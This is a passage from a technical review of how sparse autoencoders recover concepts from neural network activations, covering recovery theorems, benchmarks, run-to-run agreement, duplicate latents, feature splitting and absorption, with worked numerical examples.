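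Both conditions assume that activations are sums of concept directions. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) derives this for classifiers under idealised assumptions, including that training reaches the lowest possible loss and that the log-odds of the labels depend linearly on the concepts. The part of the activation that affects the prediction is then a linear function of the concepts if the network has enough dimensions, but the best representation is generally nonlinear if it has too few. In the linear case, if few enough concepts are present and the true directions meet the independence condition, the activation determines which concepts are present and how strongly.

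That guarantee concerns what the activation contains, and finding the directions without labels is harder. In artificial data, Zhou and Klindt recovered the concepts almost perfectly with a supervised method. An unsupervised method that also had to learn the dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true concepts when only one concept was present at a time, and did notably worse as more were present.

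### From the best dictionary to a trained one

Unlike the ideal, a real sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input only approximately, computes its code in a single pass, and probably has fewer latents than the network has concepts.

Peng and colleagues address the first two with what they call the recovery principle. The principle uses T(m), the sum of the frequencies of all concepts except the m most common. If a dictionary of m latents has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it contains a close match for every concept whose frequency is at least C × T(m). The constant C does not depend on m or on the total number of concepts.

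Common concepts are therefore learned first, and a larger dictionary is guaranteed to contain more concepts. But the guarantee can be weak. If frequency falls with the square of a concept's rank, the guaranteed number of concepts grows with the square root of the dictionary size m, so a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to contain only ten times as many. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of concepts than their theorem guarantees. The theorem also requires that, for any two concepts, each occurs without the other in a fixed share of cases. They prove a separate version for specific concepts that always occur with a more general one.

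The single pass causes a different problem. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an autoencoder with no L1 term whose encoder weights equal its decoder directions. In one example, three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the strengths 0.5, 1 and 0.8. They add up to the activation (0.5, 0.2), and an encoder with exactly the right directions computes the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). The second concept's strength has fallen from 1 to 0.2 and the third's from 0.8 to 0. The reconstruction is still perfect, so training has no error to correct. If only the third concept had been present, the encoder would have computed the correct code, (0, 0, 0.8).

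Cui and colleagues prove that the correct dictionary becomes the unique optimum as the probability that a concept is absent approaches 1. In that limit, almost every activation that contains any concept contains only one. The theorem also requires that there are exactly as many latents as concepts, and that no two concept directions have a positive cosine similarity. A space of n dimensions has room for at most 2n such directions, and the last requirement excludes even the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found. The theorem therefore does not apply to a language model that represents many times more concepts than it has dimensions.

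These theorems describe dictionaries with the lowest or nearly the lowest loss, which training may not find. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that a training method called bias adaptation recovers every concept when the data follow the paper's statistical model, in which each activation is a sum of a few concept directions with non-negative strengths. The method keeps adjusting each latent's offset so that the latent fires rarely without stopping altogether.

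The guarantee applies to bias adaptation, not to an L1 penalty or TopK. Chen and colleagues tested a practical variant of bias adaptation on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The variant matched the best available trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, and learned latents that were more consistent across training runs than those of TopK.

### What each encoder can pick out

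Sparsity cannot separate a concept from others if no latent can isolate its inputs. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each encoder implicitly assumes a particular arrangement of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate from all others, which is not true of "warm" in the temperature example.

TopK selects latents by rank. If the encoder has no offsets, doubling an activation doubles every latent's value and leaves the ranking unchanged. In that case, TopK suits concepts whose activations differ in angle but cannot distinguish concepts that differ only in strength. Its fixed k also suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions, but the concept of truth may need only one dimension and the days of the week at least two.

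These assumptions affected results on artificial data. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a companion article, describes clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster representing a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU latents had low F1 scores for a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest. In 128 dimensions, TopK reconstructed concepts poorly when they had more dimensions than k allowed. The SpaDE encoder did well on both tests. It compares the distances from an activation to learned reference points and can vary the number of active latents.

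An encoder's geometry may therefore prevent it from separating concepts even when the concepts are rare. For the same reason, two kinds of encoder can produce different dictionaries even if neither was trained badly.

### Tests on data with known concepts

Artificial data let researchers compare a learned dictionary with the true concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Concepts occurred independently, with an average of 20 present at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, matching the true number of concepts and the average number present. Apart from the heavy superposition, these conditions are close to ideal for the hypothesis that sparsity separates concepts.

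When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none. (A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested subsets of its latents to reconstruct activations on their own.) With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. Yet all three autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonable.

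In a more realistic version, the most common concepts appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three per million. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three types recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. They mainly found the most common concepts, as the recovery principle would suggest.

Non-uniqueness is an unlikely explanation for these failures. A set of 100 random directions in 100 dimensions is almost certainly linearly independent, which is enough for uniqueness with up to 50 concepts active at a time. But uniqueness theorems assume that the dictionary reconstructs activations exactly, and these autoencoders left about a third of the variance unexplained. With that much error, very different dictionaries can score equally well. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every input, which leaves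 training less room to find alternatives. The two-concept example supports this explanation, since only a tight limit favoured separation there.

*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), is a less simplified test. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. Some concepts are correlated, and 10,880 of them belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept appears only with its parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several types of autoencoder on 200 million samples each. Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of concepts, with between 15 and 45 active on average.

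They scored each latent by how well its firing matched that of the concept closest to its direction. The best autoencoder, a Matryoshka, averaged an F1 of about 0.88. They also trained a supervised classifier for each of the 4,096 most common concepts, and these averaged 0.974. The classifiers had the advantage of labels, but their scores show that the activations contained enough information to detect those concepts almost perfectly. The gap therefore comes from the limits of the autoencoders, including their small dictionaries.

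Average F1 mainly measures monosemanticity. Two latents that track the same concept can each score highly, so the benchmark separately measures uniqueness, which is the number of different concepts the latents match divided by the number of latents.

Here too, the autoencoder that explained the most variance had poor F1 scores. This type, called matching pursuit, selects latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what remains of the activation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same concepts into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its latents matched the true concepts less well, because it used accidental overlaps between concept directions to reduce the error.

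The true concepts in a real language model are unknown, and common substitutes for comparing against them can be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while keeping each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Latents can evidently be easy to describe even when their decoder directions have stayed close to random starting points.

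### Whether separate training runs agree

Agreement between dictionaries is a more indirect test. If the concepts in a network determine the best dictionary, two training runs that start from different random weights should find the same one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

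Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared 42% of their latents on Pythia-160M (32,768 latents each) and 30% on Llama 3 8B (131,072 latents each). With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a single run misses concepts that another run would have found.

Agreement fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents were active, and rose with longer training. This need not contradict the recovery principle, because if the guaranteed number of concepts grows with the square root of the dictionary's size, the guaranteed share shrinks as the dictionary grows. But Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

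They also found that autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than those with TopK, even at similar sparsity. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, identify one reason. In many language models, a single direction accounts for most of the variance in activations, up to 99.9%. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0) can reconstruct it with a value of 10. So can two latents with the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), at 6.25 each, because their second entries cancel. If k allows both latents to be active, TopK does not favour either solution, and different seeds lead to different combinations. An L1 penalty favours the single latent, because the penalty is 10 instead of 12.5.

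Delisle and Tan found the strongest effect among the latents whose individual removal most worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, 6.4% of the top 50 had a match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised this to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. Penalizing the size of the activations can therefore determine which latents a run learns when limiting the number of active latents does not.

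This explains only part of the disagreement. Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. Agreement among the top 50 latents rose sharply, but across whole dictionaries it stayed between 44% and 68%.

In response to the evidence of instability, Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, where a match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts.

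They also compared autoencoders trained on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, against at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance. Similarity between the collections is therefore unlikely to explain all of the agreement among the autoencoders.

These results show that a substantial core of directions is stable, but they do not refute Paulo and Belrose. Peng and colleagues varied the dictionary's size and data, not just the seed, and they studied embeddings of whole texts, whereas Paulo and Belrose studied activations at individual tokens. Whether a small dictionary's latents reappear in larger ones is also a different question from whether two large dictionaries agree, because rare concepts make up more of a large dictionary.

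A stable direction can also represent more than one concept. If two concepts often occur together, several training runs may learn the same blend. In the Gemini dictionary with 4,096 latents, one latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. The dictionary with 131,072 latents had separate latents for these, which supports the claim that larger dictionaries separate some blends.

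The two embedding models agreed less. Peng and colleagues compared when latents fired in the two largest dictionaries, and found about 11,000 pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7, or 8% of each dictionary. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raised the number to 27,000, or about 21%. The matches included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in computer code.

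## Why a sparsity penalty tolerates duplicates

When concepts are rare and independent, mixing them makes the code larger, so sparsity favours separate latents. But repeating a concept need not make the code larger. The L1 term applies to one input at a time and does not include the decoder directions, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. A limit on L0 does not involve them either. For a given set of activations, the sparsity term is the same whether two latents have perpendicular or identical directions.

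### One concept, two latents

Suppose a latent for redness has the direction d, of length 1. Replace it with two latents that both have the direction d and have the activations z₁ and z₂. Together they add

z₁d + z₂d = (z₁ + z₂)d

to the reconstruction. Only the sum of the activations matters here, and since activations cannot be negative, the L1 term depends on the same sum. The two latents can therefore divide the original activation in any way without changing the loss. The table shows an object with redness 3, seen once by day and once by night. All three dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly.

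| Dictionary | Code by day | Code by night | L1 per input | L0 per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | (3) | (3) | 3 | 1 |
| Two latents, one for each context | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Two latents at half strength | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 2 |

Latents that each detect redness in a different context have the same reconstruction error, L1 and L0 as a single redness latent, so an L1 penalty, TopK and BatchTopK don't distinguish between the two dictionaries. A penalty has to compare different inputs to detect this kind of duplicate. *C²R* (2026) does this with a norm across samples.

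Two copies that fire together at half strength double the L0, but this matters only when active latents are scarce. Suppose the object also has squareness 1 and k is 2. The two copies of redness, at 1.5 each, use up both active latents, so the reconstruction omits squareness and has a squared error of 1. If k is 3, all three latents can fire and the error is zero. Simple inputs need fewer than k latents, so even TopK can tolerate copies that fire together.

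Splitting an activation equally between two duplicate directions is a case statisticians know from the lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty. Finding the best code for one input with a fixed dictionary is a lasso problem. *Multiple Equivalent Solutions for the Lasso* (2017) notes that when several solutions reach the lowest loss, they all make the same predictions and have the same L1 norm. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that such ties have probability zero if the dictionary's entries are drawn from a continuous distribution. But a trained dictionary is not a random draw, and the L1 term has no direct gradient pushing two directions apart.

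### Merging latents that fire together

Some researchers argue that sparsity does remove redundant latents. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) argues that a second latent with the same information does not improve the reconstruction, so the L1 penalty suppresses it. Zhang and Wang similarly argue that two latents with nearly identical encoder weights fire on the same inputs at the same strength, so a single latent with the direction dᵢ + dⱼ could replace them, with the same reconstruction and a lower sparsity penalty.

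The size of the saving depends on the angle between the directions. Let two latents have directions of length 1 with cosine similarity c, and let both have the activation a. They add a(d₁ + d₂) to the reconstruction, a vector of length a√(2 + 2c). The merged latent's direction must also have length 1, so its activation has to be a√(2 + 2c). Merging therefore lowers L1 from 2a to a√(2 + 2c), which saves

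2 − √(2 + 2c)

per unit of activation.

| Cosine similarity | Saving in L1 | Saving in L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The L1 term thus most strongly favors merging latents with perpendicular directions, which are the least likely to be duplicates, and does not favor merging exact copies. When a copy takes on half of the original latent's activation, the original's activation falls by the same amount. Oursland's argument adds the copy's activation to the penalty but omits this reduction.

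Merging two latents that fire on the same input lowers L0 by one, whatever the angle between their decoder directions. A tight limit on L0 therefore favours merging unrelated latents that fire together as much as it favours merging duplicates that do. Merging copies that divide a concept by context lowers neither L0 nor L1, because those copies never fire on the same input.

The formula also fits the evidence that L1 penalties can remove some redundancy. In the earlier example of a dominant direction, one latent replaced two that had activations of 6.25 each and a cosine similarity of 0.28. The formula gives a saving of 6.25 × 0.4 = 2.5, which is the difference between the two L1 penalties. The improvement Delisle and Tan found when they added an L1 penalty to TopK therefore concerns latents that are only partly aligned, for which merging still lowers the penalty.

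In real dictionaries, Zhang and Wang compared pairs of latents whose cosine similarity was at least 0.7 to matched pairs from the same autoencoder, which fired about as often but had a similarity below 0.3. The two latents fired on largely the same tokens in 27% of the high-similarity pairs, but in only 2% of the low-similarity pairs. Merging would leave this pattern if it removed latents with different directions and spared those with similar ones. But latents with similar directions often have related meanings, which alone would make them fire together more often.

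### Splitting in larger dictionaries

Even if duplicates leave the loss unchanged, that does not explain why training would produce them, since a spare latent could lower the loss by representing a concept that the dictionary still lacks. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* formalizes this by treating training as a choice of how many latents to give each concept. Suppose a concept is either absent or present at strength 1. When present, it contributes a loss of 1 if it has no latent and λ if it has one. A second latent would neither raise nor lower this loss, so the best dictionary gives one latent to each of the most common concepts.

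Zhang and Wang trained 105 autoencoders with 256 to 1,024 latents on artificial activations built from only 128 concepts. Although every autoencoder had more latents than there were concepts, just 81 of about 18.6 million pairs of live latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The latents still matched individual concepts poorly. On a scale where 1 means that a latent fires only when one particular concept is present, and 0 means that its firing is unrelated to the concept, the average was about 0.1.

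The best allocation of latents changes when adding more latents for the same concept keeps lowering the loss. The concept can then split among several latents, each covering different contexts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, full stops and commas.

A small calculation shows what splitting can gain. Suppose the activation for each of these marks combines a shared punctuation direction, at strength 1, with a direction of its own, at strength 0.5, and all four directions are perpendicular. A dictionary could represent the marks in three ways:

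- One latent for punctuation leaves a squared error of 0.25, with an L1 of 1.
- A punctuation latent plus a latent for each mark's own direction gives a perfect reconstruction, with two latents active and an L1 of 1.5.
- One latent for each complete mark also gives a perfect reconstruction, with one latent active and an L1 of 1.12.

Among the perfect reconstructions, sparsity favours the latents for complete marks, even though any two of their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. No latent then represents punctuation as a whole, which may be the category the language model uses, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. The Matryoshka paper also cites a finding that, when a dictionary was doubled in size, only a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represented new concepts. The others represented concepts similar to those in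 the smaller dictionary, but fired more sparsely. Whether "comma" and "full stop" count as redundant depends, as with pronouns, on how finely one divides the concepts.

The L1 term also favours similar directions when a concept needs more than one dimension. If a concept's activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, as the days of the week roughly do in some models, four latents at right angles can reconstruct every point with an average L1 of 1.27. Eight evenly spaced latents lower the average to 1.05, and 24 lower it to 1.01, because each point lies closer to some latent's direction. The cosine similarity between neighbouring directions rises from 0 to 0.71 and then to 0.97.

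*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of this result. When a concept's activations fill a circle or sphere evenly, perpendicular directions that already span it never give the lowest L1-regularised loss, provided the penalty is not too strong. This is because the penalty shrinks the latents' activations, which leaves a reconstruction error. In two dimensions, the error is (λ, λ) for an activation with two large positive entries. This error points along the diagonal and has length 1.41λ, so a small activation of a diagonal latent reduces the reconstruction loss by more than the λ per unit it adds to the penalty.

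They also show that gradually changing the directions can lower the loss of a dictionary that contains exact copies of the perpendicular directions. For concepts like these, the L1 term therefore favours directions in between over exact duplicates, and these in-between directions become near-duplicates as the dictionary grows. The proof assumes the best possible code for every input, which a single-pass encoder may not find, and it does not cover TopK.

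Dalili and Mahdavi prove a narrower result for a strict limit of k active latents. If k is smaller than a concept's number of dimensions, the number of directions needed grows without bound as the permitted error shrinks. If k is at least the number of dimensions, perpendicular directions suffice. Since k is usually 32 or more, the theorem has little relevance to a two-dimensional concept. In practice, a concept can still be spread across many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to month names in the language model Mistral-7B, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the group's activation.

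Splitting a common concept can also lower the loss more than learning a rare one. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the circular concept occurs on 1% of inputs. Splitting it across eight latents instead of four lowers the average loss by about 0.00022, or 0.000055 per added latent. A latent for a new concept that occurs once in 100,000 inputs, at strength 1, lowers it by only 0.000009. In a simulation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, a single common concept used so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts.

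That outcome depends on how quickly the gains from splitting run out. When the researchers trained autoencoders on circles and spheres, the loss kept falling as they added latents, but the gains soon stopped when the activations also varied in their distance from the centre. The researchers do not know which case better describes real networks.

Feature splitting can also depend on the strength of the penalty, λ. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested networks with 64 hidden neurons on simple logical tasks, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. The number of features kept growing with the dictionary when λ was 0.01, but levelled off when λ was 0.1 or more. A stronger L1 penalty can therefore limit splitting in a small network with few features to find, even though it has no term for the similarity between feature directions.

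### Penalties on dead latents

Researchers generally want to avoid dead latents, but penalising them can make a duplicate lower the loss when it would otherwise leave the loss unchanged. Suppose a dictionary has five latents for four concepts, and one latent is dead. If the dead latent takes over redness at night from the existing redness latent, the dead-latent penalty disappears while reconstruction error, L1 and L0 stay the same, so the total loss falls. Zhang and Wang suggest that penalties on dead latents may favour sharding for this reason, though they did not test it by training autoencoders with and without such a penalty.

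An experiment by Oursland shows the same effect in a different kind of model. The model had 64 units, no decoder and no L1 penalty, and learned from images of handwritten digits. With only a term that attracted units towards the data, all 64 died. Adding a second term, which penalised units whose output hardly varied, kept every unit alive but left many of them highly correlated. Oursland's redundancy score, the sum of squared correlations between different units, was 1,875, or a typical correlation of about 0.68. Adding a third term, which penalised correlation, lowered the score to 29, or a typical correlation of about 0.08. The experiment does not test whether an L1 penalty would have made the units different, and Oursland's comparison with a standard sparse autoencoder did not measure redundancy.

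The auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues use is less likely to create duplicates, because it trains dead latents on what the live ones fail to reconstruct. With an L1 penalty, however, shrinkage causes live latents to reconstruct only part of the concepts they represent. In the earlier shrinkage example, the true value was 1 and the latent converged to ½. The missing half lies along the same direction, so a dead latent trained on it could learn a copy. Once both latents fire, any activations that add up to ½ give the same minimum loss, so the loss does not favour removing either latent. TopK does not create duplicates in this way because it does not cause shrinkage.

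A low share of dead latents is weak evidence of diversity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this share measures how much of a dictionary is in use, and that matching the active latents to the network's features requires further evaluation.

### Redundancy among dominant latents

Zhang and Wang looked for redundancy in more than 600 autoencoders of seven types. They suspected that averages over a whole dictionary might hide problems in the latents that matter most, so they ranked latents by dominance. On a given input, a latent's dominance is its activation divided by the sum of all activations:

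ρᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) / (the sum of zⱼ(x) over all j)

In the code (3, 1, 0, 0), the first latent has a dominance of 0.75 and the second 0.25. Zhang and Wang averaged each latent's dominance over many inputs and divided each dictionary's latents into quarters, from most to least dominant.

They then counted how many other latents each latent was aligned with, using the 0.7 threshold and leaving out latents that never fired. In the median autoencoder, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many aligned partners as the average live latent. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5% of the autoencoders.

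Redundancy varied greatly. In one configuration with 65,536 latents, trained on a one-layer model of children's stories, 29% of the most dominant quarter of latents belonged to aligned pairs, and there were about 1.3 million such pairs. The average share for each type of autoencoder ranged from 0.2% to 3.8%. ReLU autoencoders, which use an L1 penalty, had the most redundancy overall. This counts somewhat against the claim that L1 suppresses copies, but the types also differed in how sparse they were, and Zhang and Wang trained their own autoencoders on only 74 million tokens.

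Dominant latents were also slightly less monosemantic. To test this, Zhang and Wang had a language model write a short explanation of each latent, then use the explanation to rank three pieces of text by how strongly they activated the latent. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Random guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. The gap persisted when they compared latents that fired about equally often, allowed longer explanations or changed the language models involved.

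The pattern was less consistent in larger networks. The most dominant quarter scored lower in 75% of the autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, no more often than the roughly 50% expected by chance.

These results are correlations. Zhang and Wang did not change a latent's dominance to see whether its redundancy or monosemanticity changed. They also did not match latents by content, and dominant latents may more often represent broad grammatical patterns that are hard to describe. Dominance measures a latent's share of the autoencoder's activation, not its effect on the language model's output.

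They also report that sparser autoencoders often had more dominant latents, and ask whether stronger sparsity concentrates activity instead of dividing it into finer concepts. Part of this relationship follows from how dominance is defined. Each of ten equally active latents has a dominance of 10%, compared with 1% for each of a hundred.

### Similar effects in separate contexts

Among pairs of latents with aligned directions, the encoder weights of the most dominant latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for the rest, which leaves dominant latents more room for sharding. Zhang and Wang found that about 3% of aligned pairs also had dissimilar encoder weights and almost never fired together. More than half of the autoencoders with an average L0 below 50 had at least one such pair, so sharding does not require a loose limit on sparsity.

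The clearest case is the earlier pair of latents, one for "the" and one for possessives such as "whose". When Zhang and Wang added either latent's direction to activations, "aim" became more likely as the next word. The two latents' encoder weights had a cosine similarity of only 0.21. The direction for "the" raised the score for "aim" on 15 of the 18 prompts and the direction for possessives raised it on 16, and the two effects varied in almost the same way from prompt to prompt.

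To check whether any change of that size would do the same, they added a control pair of directions, nearly perpendicular to the originals, from latents that fired equally often. The original pair raised the score for "aim" by an average of 0.47 more than the control pair did (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.60).

This is causal evidence that the two directions affect the language model similarly, and firing patterns alone could not have shown it. But it concerns one pair and one word, which Zhang and Wang chose after an exploratory search. Some similarity in effect is also unsurprising for vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.74. The researchers added the directions directly, without using the encoder, so the test does not explain why training produced two latents.

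The two latents may also represent distinct grammatical concepts that happen to have similar effects. Zhang and Wang had a language model compare the contexts of aligned latents that fired separately. In 16% of the pairs, the model consistently identified two subclasses of a common category, such as singular and plural pronouns. More than half of the pairs had too little evidence to judge, so it is unclear how often sharding repeats one concept rather than separating two closely related ones.

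## General and specific concepts: how sparsity rewards absorption

Duplicate latents for one concept can leave the loss unchanged, but when one concept always accompanies another, sparsity makes the loss lower for overlapping latents than for separate ones. The word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" has to activate both on that word. If the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the dictionary can activate that latent alone and leave the "starts with S" latent silent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The "starts with S" latent still fires on most other words that start with S, so someone who looks only at its strongest examples would probably label it correctly and not notice that it is silent on "short".

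### A parent and a child in 100 inputs

In a hypothetical set of 100 inputs, a general concept (the parent) occurs in 25, and a specific concept (the child) occurs in 5 of those 25. Each concept has strength 1 when present, and the parent and child directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table gives the codes for two dictionaries, with the parent latent first.

| Dictionary | Code for parent alone (20 inputs) | Code for parent and child (5 inputs) | Total L0 | Total L1 |
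|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 30 | 30 |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 25 | 27.1 |

In the absorbed dictionary, the child latent has the direction (0.71, 0.71), so a value of 1.41 reconstructs both concepts. Both dictionaries reconstruct all 100 inputs exactly, but the absorbed one has a lower sparsity penalty under both L0 and L1.

Absorption violates both conditions for diversity. The child latent blends two concepts, and the parent's direction appears in two latents, which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.71. A researcher who checked only which latents fire together, however, would conclude that the absorbed dictionary was better separated. In the separate dictionary, the two latents have a phi coefficient of 0.40, because the child latent never fires without the parent latent. In the absorbed dictionary they never fire together, and phi is −0.11.

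### The proof

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss by moving gradually from one dictionary to the other. Let f₁ be the parent's direction, f₂ the child's, and δ a number between 0 (separate) and 1 (fully absorbed):

parent latent: encoder f₁ − δf₂, decoder f₁

child latent: encoder f₂, decoder f₂ + δf₁

When only the parent is present, the code is (1, 0) for every δ. When both are present, the code is (1 − δ, 1), and the reconstruction is

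(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The child latent supplies exactly the part of f₁ that the parent latent gives up, so the error is always zero. If the parent occurs alone with probability p₁₀ and with the child with probability p₁₁, the expected L1 is

p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ)

This falls steadily as δ rises. For the 100 inputs, it falls from a total of 30 to 25, not to 27.1, because the proof does not hold decoder directions at length 1. The child latent's decoder has length √(1 + δ²). Rescaling it to length 1 multiplies the latent's activation by the same amount, and the L1 for an input with both concepts becomes

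1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This is 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so the usual constraint reduces the saving but does not reverse it.

L0, by contrast, doesn't fall until δ reaches 1, because both latents stay active on the shared inputs until then. But TopK can still reward each increase in δ. If k allows only one active latent, TopK keeps the child latent on a shared input and drops the parent. This leaves a squared error of (1 − δ)², so reconstruction improves as absorption increases.

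The proof compares only dictionaries along this one path, so it shows that the separate dictionary is not optimal, but not that full absorption beats every alternative. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a more general result. With an L1 penalty, decoder directions of length 1 and the best possible code for each input, a dictionary in which one latent fires only when another does cannot be even a local optimum unless the two latents have identical directions.

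If a small amount δ of the parent's direction is transferred to the child latent on the inputs they share, the parent latent's activation falls by δ, while the child latent's rises by only about δc, where c is the cosine similarity between the two latents. Total activation therefore falls by about δ(1 − c), so sparsity rewards the transfer whenever c is below 1. Absorption ends this instability by making the two latents mutually exclusive. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a kind of splitting, in which the parent latent comes to represent the cases that no specific latent covers.

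To test the theory, Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents from an autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations on the kind of text used in training. Violations appeared on computer code and on French and German Wikipedia, and tended to be parent-child pairs. The lack of violations on training-like text is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because one input on which the child latent fires strongly without the parent can be enough to satisfy the condition. The test therefore excludes strict parent-child pairs but not looser ones.

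### Four artificial concepts

Chanin and colleagues also trained small autoencoders to see whether absorption would arise in practice. They generated activations from four concepts with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. One concept occurred in 25% of activations and the other three in 5% each, all with strength 1. The autoencoder had four latents and an L1 penalty.

When the concepts occurred independently, each latent learned one concept perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts occur only with the common one, while keeping its frequency at 5% of activations. The common concept's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer concept was present, and the rarer concept's latent learned a direction that combined the two. The latents for the two independent concepts remained correct. Since the frequencies, directions and number of latents were the same in both runs,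 the hierarchy must have caused the absorption.

A further experiment used BatchTopK, which has no L1 term. The data contained 12 concepts, with a parent present in 40% of activations and its child in 60% of those. The other ten occurred independently, each in 15% of activations, so an activation contained 2.14 concepts on average. With k set to 2, slightly too few to represent every concept separately, the autoencoder again learned a clear absorption pattern.

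### Varying strengths and exceptions

Full absorption reconstructs activations exactly only if the parent and child always occur in the same ratio. A child latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can represent (1, 1) or (2, 2), but not (0.9, 1). When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, they found partial absorption:

| True strengths (parent, child) | Parent latent | Child latent |
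|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| (0.75, 1) | 0 | 1.26 |

These values fit the formula above with δ at about 0.78. The child latent supplies a fixed 0.78 of the parent's direction, and the parent latent adds the rest. If the parent's strength drops below 0.78, the parent latent is inactive. At strengths (1, 1), the code's L1 is 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents, so sparsity still favours the overlap.

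Absorption also weakens when the child concept sometimes occurs without its parent, because in those cases a child latent that carries the parent's direction wrongly adds it to the reconstruction. In another run, the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 when both concepts were present, down from 1 when the parent was alone. Some absorption can therefore occur even when one concept is not a strict subset of the other.

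These results describe solutions that lower the loss, but training may not reach them. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that many mixed dictionaries are partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not lower the loss. In one example, a single latent fires for two concepts and a second latent never fires, even though using both would remove the error. The paper also connects absorption to partial minima, using an example in which one latent fires for border collies and another for all other dog breeds. Training could therefore get stuck in an absorbed solution even when a better one exists. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, and gradient descent may escape because it changes the encoder and decoder together.

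### Absorption in language models

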